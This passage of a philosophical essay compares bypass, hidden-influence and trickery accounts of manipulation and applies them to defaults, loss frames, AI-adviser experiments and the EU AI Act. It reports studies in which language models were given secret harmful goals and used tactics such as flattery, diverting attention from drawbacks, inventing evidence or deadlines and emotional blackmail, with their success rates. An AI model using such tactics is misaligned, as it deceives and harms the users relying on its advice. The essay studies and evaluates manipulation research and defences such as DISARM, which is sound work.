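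But suppose the surgeon slips Leila a drug that lowers her estimate from 25 per cent to exactly 10. On Noggle's account, he hasn't manipulated her. Noggle could rightly say that drugging someone without her consent is a serious wrong of another kind. Many people would still say that the surgeon also manipulated her, and a bypass account can easily explain why.

### Defaults and loss frames

Sunstein thinks defaults stick partly because of suggestion and partly because of inertia. A trickery account can easily handle suggestion. If employees take automatic enrolment in a savings plan as advice, that advice can be honest or dishonest. An employer who chose the plan because its provider pays him a commission gives staff the false impression that he chose it for their benefit.

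Inertia is more complicated. One employee wants to save but never gets round to filling in the forms, so automatic enrolment helps her do what she already thinks best. Another has decided to pay off her debts first but keeps putting off the opt-out form. If the employer is counting on that delay, he is exploiting her akrasia, or failure to act on her own judgment, which counts as manipulation on Noggle's Mistake Account.

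A third employee has never thought about pensions and doesn't know that she has one. The default has given her no false belief, excessive fear or irrational desire. A trickery theorist can say that she lacks a relevant fact, but she would have lacked one under the opposite default too. The hidden-influence account is at least useful here, because it considers whether she could easily have found out about the pension. On that account, an employer who sent everyone a clear letter seems less manipulative than one who mentioned the plan on page 40 of a handbook.

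However, defaults may not always have much power. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which 223 default nudges showed no overall effect distinguishable from zero. Sunstein himself notes that people reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy.

A loss frame relies on loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. A government that wants people to save energy can tell them how much money they lose by doing nothing, rather than how much they would gain by acting. Sunstein thinks this probably isn't manipulation, since people can still assess the overall effects. But he thinks it is reasonable to say that American banks manipulated customers by urging them not to "lose" their overdraft protection. The protection was expensive, and after a rule change the banks needed customers to opt in to it.

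Customers could do the sums in both cases, so it is hard to see why only one engaged their deliberation sufficiently. The trickery account explains the difference better. The banks wanted people to think of a costly way of borrowing as a kind of safety device. The household that wastes energy really is losing money, and if it has given this too little attention, the loss frame corrects the mistake. If it already worries too much about its bills, the same frame makes things worse, as the surgeon's sentence did with Owen.

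### AI advisers with a hidden aim

Unlike a surgeon, who has one consultation and a few ways to describe a risk, a chatbot can keep talking and adjust what it says to each answer. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI adviser steers people toward harmful choices. They randomly assigned 233 adults to one of three advisers, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral adviser was designed to help the user. The manipulative adviser had a hidden goal of steering the user toward a specific harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics, which the researchers drew partly from Noggle's 2020 paper on pressure and trickery.

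Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either financial or emotional. The financial ones involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. One option suited the user's needs and budget. The others were a probable scam, a product with expensive features the user didn't need, and a cheap one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. The emotional ones were about low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend and criticism at work. The best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the others were to avoid it, vent about it or blame oneself.

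Participants rated all the options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice. The advisers knew each participant's scores on a short personality test. The manipulative advisers earned 100 imaginary points if the participant chose the secret target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.

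| Adviser | Financial: moved to a harmful option | Financial: moved to the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Secret goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Secret goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The secret goal raised the share of harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of situation. These are large effects for one conversation, though people may be more careful with their own money than with an imaginary budget. The figures for harmful shifts include people who moved from one bad option to another.

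Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. In their comments afterwards, 23 of the 154 people who had a manipulative adviser mentioned signs that it was trying to influence them. The researchers hadn't asked about this directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. But more than three-quarters of the people in each manipulative group described their adviser as helpful.

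The experiment doesn't isolate cognitive biases, because the advisers could also flatter people and invent facts. We can still compare how the two accounts classify some of the tactics on the list. The table's percentages show how often the adviser with the list used each tactic.

| Tactic | Financial replies | Emotional replies | Hidden-influence account | Trickery account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
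| Dwelling on how happy a choice will make the user | 29.8% | 45.8% | Unclear: the appeal is in plain view | Manipulative if the choice won't make her happy |
| Diverting attention from a drawback | 23.1% | 14.4% | Manipulative only if she can't easily see the change of subject | Manipulative if the drawback matters |
| Presenting a drawback as a benefit | 15.8% | 8.8% | Unclear: she can see the argument | Manipulative if it gives her a bad reason |
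| Inventing evidence | 3.9% | 1.9% | Manipulative if she can't easily check it | Manipulative: it gives her a false belief |
| Inventing a deadline | 3.0% | 0.3% | Manipulative if she can't easily check it | Manipulative: it gives her a false belief |

The trickery account classifies the first three tactics better. In the researchers' example of diversion, the adviser suggests not focusing on the price for now and asks whether the user has understood the features. This is manipulative, even though nothing about it is hidden, because the user has a budget and the adviser wants her to forget it. If she had been worrying about a difference of a few pence, the same remark might have been good advice. Likewise, it is fine to tell someone how much she will enjoy a fitness tracker if she will, but not if the tracker doesn't exist.

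Both accounts can explain why inventing evidence or deadlines is manipulative, but the trickery account does so more directly, because on that account it doesn't matter how easily the user could have checked. If the sale really does end tonight, though, the adviser who says so is telling the user something true and relevant, and mentioning it would be manipulative only if the adviser were trying to make her give the deadline too much weight.

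A defender of the hidden-influence account could point out that the adviser's aim was hidden throughout, whichever tactic it used. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, since giving the adviser a list of tactics made almost no difference. But this doesn't show that secrecy caused the harm. GPT-4o may not have needed the list, because the adviser without it was free to use the same tactics and was instructed to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying.

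Two more groups would help distinguish between the explanations. One would get an adviser that admits it earns points for selling the worse product, then uses the same tactics. If this group still made many more harmful choices than the group with the neutral adviser, concealing the aim couldn't be the whole explanation. The second new group would get an adviser that secretly earns points for steering people to the best option and is allowed to use only accurate and relevant facts. There would be some reason to call this adviser manipulative on the hidden-influence account, but on the trickery account it would just be giving good advice.

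## How do AI tests and laws define manipulation, and what would a trickery definition change?

Sabour and colleagues drew on Noggle's work, but several other recent AI tests define manipulation in the terms of the bypass account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks for policymakers, contrasts rational persuasion with manipulation, which it describes as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". This is close to the hidden-influence account, but the word "full" makes it broader. People rarely understand fully why an argument convinced them, so taken literally, the definition covers much honest persuasion. The report acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

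Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind combine two accounts of manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define it as influencing a decision by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" the target's capacity to reason. "Circumventing" fits the bypass account, while "depreciating" is closer to Hanna's idea of making deliberation worse. They add that this puts the target in what Noggle calls a faulty mental state. They also treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as trickery theorists do.

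*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a set of test conversations for language models, defines manipulation as "strategic and covert" influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals.

### Open pressure on the lists

Researchers can't count "covert influence" directly, so they list tactics and count those. Some of the tactics don't fit the definitions.

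| Source | Main idea in the definition | Tactics mentioned that can work in the open |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The target lacks full awareness or understanding | Blackmail by AI agents |
| Akbulut and colleagues | The influencer circumvents or depreciates reasoning | Appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform |
| Yue and colleagues | The influence is covert and disrupts deliberation | Emotional blackmail |

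The mismatch is clearest for Yue and colleagues, who describe emotional blackmail as threatening people with bad consequences, such as anger or the cold shoulder, to force them to compromise. A threat works only if its target notices it. They could reply that the AI still hides its underlying goal, but a companion could use emotional blackmail while openly saying that it wants the user to stay.

Akbulut and colleagues' definition can include more, because an open guilt trip might still make someone reason worse. Pressure to conform is harder to include, because a boy whose friends really will think less of him if he doesn't smoke may reason well about what they will think.

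### Ten thousand conversations with Gemini

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and gave their view again.

One group talked to a model that had a secret goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another group's model had the same kind of goal, but the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Both groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. A control group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side.

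The researchers also checked whether people would act on their views. Participants could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a bonus payment to donate, to invest or to try the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of eight manipulative cues in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the other model. The cues included false promises, false urgency, making people doubt their own perception, and the kinds of open pressure in the table.

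Using more of these cues usually didn't make the model more effective. On policy, both models changed views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two models. On investments, both also did better than the cards, and the model with manipulative instructions was more likely to strengthen a view people already leaned towards. The effects were weakest for supplements, where the model without those instructions strengthened existing views less often than the cards did.

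Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other groups correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

On a trickery account, we can't tell from these results how many people the model manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts anyone who moved toward the model's goal, whether because of a good argument or a false promise. The model that had to avoid deception may have succeeded by giving people sound reasons. It may also have misled them by leaving out facts that weighed against its goal, which none of the eight cues would detect.

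The control group's cards were also one-sided, so by Noggle's ideal for attention they may have led people astray too. The experiment compares a biased chatbot with biased cards and doesn't measure how either compares with balanced information.

### Thirteen models and a simulated user

Yue and colleagues replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which played a user with particular weaknesses in every conversation. They wrote 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, shopping and life plans, and tested 13 models on each. The model being tested received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and wrote out its private strategy before each of its four replies.

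Another copy of GPT-4o read the strategy and the replies and scored each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150 points. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it was about as capable. The most common tactics were flattery or excessive empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and pretending to be neutral. No model flatly denied facts the user had described.

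The judge also rated the user's resistance, meaning how well the user kept an independent view. Resistance was lower when manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89. Among the individual tactics, emotional blackmail had the strongest negative correlation with resistance (−0.81), so it appeared to be the most effective, even though it fits the word "covert" worst.

That result is weaker than it looks. The prompt specified a 30 to 60 per cent chance that the simulated user would waver whenever the AI targeted one of its weaknesses. The same judge gave both scores at once, so rating a conversation as manipulative may have led it to give a low resistance score. People's ratings of 1,680 of the conversations had a correlation of only 0.459 with the judge's.

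The scores also depend on the models' instructions. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence each fell by more than a point. GPT-5.4's users resisted about equally well regardless of its instructions.

The judge was told to count even "one extra empathetic sentence" as manipulation if the model had planned it as part of a strategy. By Noggle's standard, a kind remark to someone who is sad isn't manipulative just because the speaker thought about it first. We would also have to know what fault, if any, the model was trying to cause in the user's beliefs, desires or emotions.

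Some scoring rules already depend on whether the model believes what it tells the user. One tactic they cover is knowingly agreeing with a user's mistake. To detect it, the judge compares what the model wrote privately with what it told the user. This test is very close to Noggle's influencer-relative standard.

### Does revealing a tactic weaken it?

If manipulation depends on secrecy, exposing it should help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a secret, harmful goal, such as steering someone towards risky financial decisions. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled manipulative replies, and users could click to see which tactic a reply used, how it might affect them and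 what hidden aim it served.

People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. People with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and were less inclined to follow its advice.

This is good evidence that exposing a tactic can protect people from it, and it partly fills the gap left by Sabour and colleagues' experiment. But it doesn't show that being hidden made the tactics manipulative. A trickery theorist would expect the same result, since lies and bad arguments also work less well once someone has pointed them out.

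The interface also revealed several things at once, including the tactics and the hidden aim. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part helped. Learning the aim alone might be enough. If a friend tells you that your financial adviser wants you to make risky investments, you have an excellent reason to ignore the adviser, even if you learn nothing about his tactics. Showing one group only the tactics and another only the hidden aim would help separate the two effects. A further group could see the same warnings on accurate advice from an honest chatbot. If they rejected that advice too, the warnings would be working partly by making people distrust advice in general.

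The remaining 3.3 points aren't clear evidence that the tactics still work once disclosed, either. The chatbot sent three replies before the first warning, and those may account for the shift.

The experiment also didn't test the kind of pressure that poses the biggest problem for the hidden-influence account. It measured beliefs, but Ruth's beliefs about burglar alarms didn't change when the salesman wore her down. She already knew he was pestering her, so a warning label would have told her nothing new. Participants who had the warnings still went along with the chatbot without objecting in about 40 per cent of their messages.

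DISARM also took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, which an ordinary user's software wouldn't have. Hidden manipulation is hard to identify from the text alone, even for people who are looking for it. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies this way, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead to a decision that the person wouldn't otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

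The Act's wording draws on several accounts. Subliminal messages are the standard example for the literal bypass account, and deception is the simplest kind of trickery. The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative", but *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains it as covering techniques meant to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or other weaknesses.

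However, the Act's introductory text also covers people who know that something is influencing them but can't control or resist it, so the ban isn't limited to hidden influence. Wilson, who knew exactly why Adams was offering him drinks, seems to fit this description.

The ban less clearly covers a user who stays up late because her AI companion keeps begging her to stay, even though she knows she should go to bed. The European Commission describes an informed decision as one made with an understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect one's behaviour. She may understand all of this and still act against her judgment. A regulator could rely on the Commission's references to autonomy to include her, but the word "informed" fits cases of false belief better than cases of weak will.

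The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. A system might pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they win approval from the people who rate its answers. The European Commission treats these cases as potentially covered, but says a chatbot that makes things up by accident may not be using a deceptive technique, especially if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. Under the Act, the test for the program with the table of minutes is therefore what it does to users, whereas under Noggle's account it is what somebody was trying to do.

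The law comes close to the ideal-deviation account on emotional appeals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines allow an AI system to appeal to emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. The famine appeal to Helen would probably pass. The message about her companion's suffering might count as deceptive, but one late night is hardly significant harm. A regulator would have a better case if such messages had made her dependent on the app over several months, since the Commission says that psychological harm can accumulate.

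The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission says that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly. It released its guidelines that February, though the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is dated 29 July. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 5 means, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

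### A test based on ideal deviation

A trickery theorist would test an AI system by measuring whether people end up further from the ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, rather than by counting tactics or measuring how far people move towards the AI's goal.

Suppose Nadia sleeps badly and asks an AI adviser about two supplements. One works quickly but makes 30 in 100 users groggy the next morning. The other works more slowly but doesn't cause grogginess. The adviser has a hidden goal of selling the fast one.

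A week before the conversation, researchers give Nadia accurate information and plenty of time, and ask how much a clear head in the morning matters to her compared with falling asleep quickly. They also ask a panel of sleep doctors how worried a person in her position should be about one bad night. Then they question her immediately before and after she talks to the adviser. For each answer, they calculate:

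movement away from the ideal = distance afterwards − distance before

The table gives some invented results.

| What the researchers ask | Standard | Before | After | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many users in 100 will be groggy? | 30, the known figure | 35 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| How much does a clear head matter, out of 100? | 70, her considered answer | 68 | 40 | 2 | 30 |
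| How worried is she about one bad night, out of 100? | 10 to 30, the doctors' range | 30 | 65 | 0 | 35 |

Nadia has moved away from the standard on all three measures, by 10, 28 and 35 points. People's answers drift anyway, so the researchers would compare her group with a second group that talked to an adviser with no hidden goal.

They would also have to question the adviser in a neutral setting, as Ren and colleagues did with their models. If it gives the right figure there but tells Nadia that hardly anyone gets groggy, it has probably tried to mislead her.

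### What the test would catch

First, this test would separate good persuasion from bad. Among experiments on AI models' capacity to manipulate, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists one in which conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points. The report notes that this was arguably beneficial. On a trickery account, it wasn't manipulation if the AI used accurate and relevant facts. The test would also help to fill a gap in the evidence that the report identifies, which is whether AI systems are as good at creating false beliefs as true ones.

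It would also catch an adviser that misleads people calmly. Such an adviser may never mention guilt, fear or deadlines, so a judge with a list of tactics could easily miss it. If Nadia comes away thinking that the fast supplement rarely makes anyone groggy, the test detects her error however polite the adviser was.

Because the test looks at individuals, it would also catch errors like Owen's, which an improved average can hide.

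### What it would wrongly clear

An adviser could act manipulatively and still pass the test. If it lies to Nadia and she doesn't believe it, her answers don't change. Questioning the model would help here, as long as the researchers also read the conversation and not only the final scores.

They would also need to do this for successful lies. The aunt who invented a cousin's death left her nephew with the right amount of fear of smoking. Testing only his beliefs about the risks of smoking would miss her lie, because his false belief was about his cousin.

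Some pressure would also pass because it leaves a user's beliefs and considered preferences unchanged. Like the second teenager's father, she may give in because refusing has become the worse choice. Pressure is easier to catch when a user, like Ruth, acts against her considered preferences, but researchers would have to compare those preferences with what she does, not just ask what she thinks of the alarm.

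The test could also miss slow manipulation. If someone has talked to a companion every day for a year, it may have already shaped their "considered" answers. Researchers would have to question people before they started using the companion, and few companies would want to wait a year for the results.

### Where there is no agreed standard

Nadia's case is easy because the figure for grogginess is known, but many questions people ask chatbots have no such figure. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they supported particular government policies, on which informed people disagree. Researchers could still check the factual claims behind a policy, but they would have to agree on which facts are relevant, and campaigners on each side would list different ones.

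Preferences raise a different problem, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Perhaps the adviser reminded Nadia that she is on holiday and can sleep late, so a clear head matters less this week. The researchers could give her the full facts and ask again a few days later. If her answer returned to about 70, the adviser had probably only tempted her. If it stayed at 40, she might have learned something, or the manipulation might have lasted.

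Emotions are the hardest to measure. Sleep doctors may roughly agree about how worrying a bad night is, but nobody has comparable expertise in how guilty a user should feel about saying goodnight to a chatbot. A cautious test would count only emotions outside the range every member of a varied panel accepted. When the emotion is fear of a well-understood risk, that range might be narrow enough to be useful, but for guilt or affection towards an AI companion, it could easily cover most of the scale, and almost everything would then pass the test.
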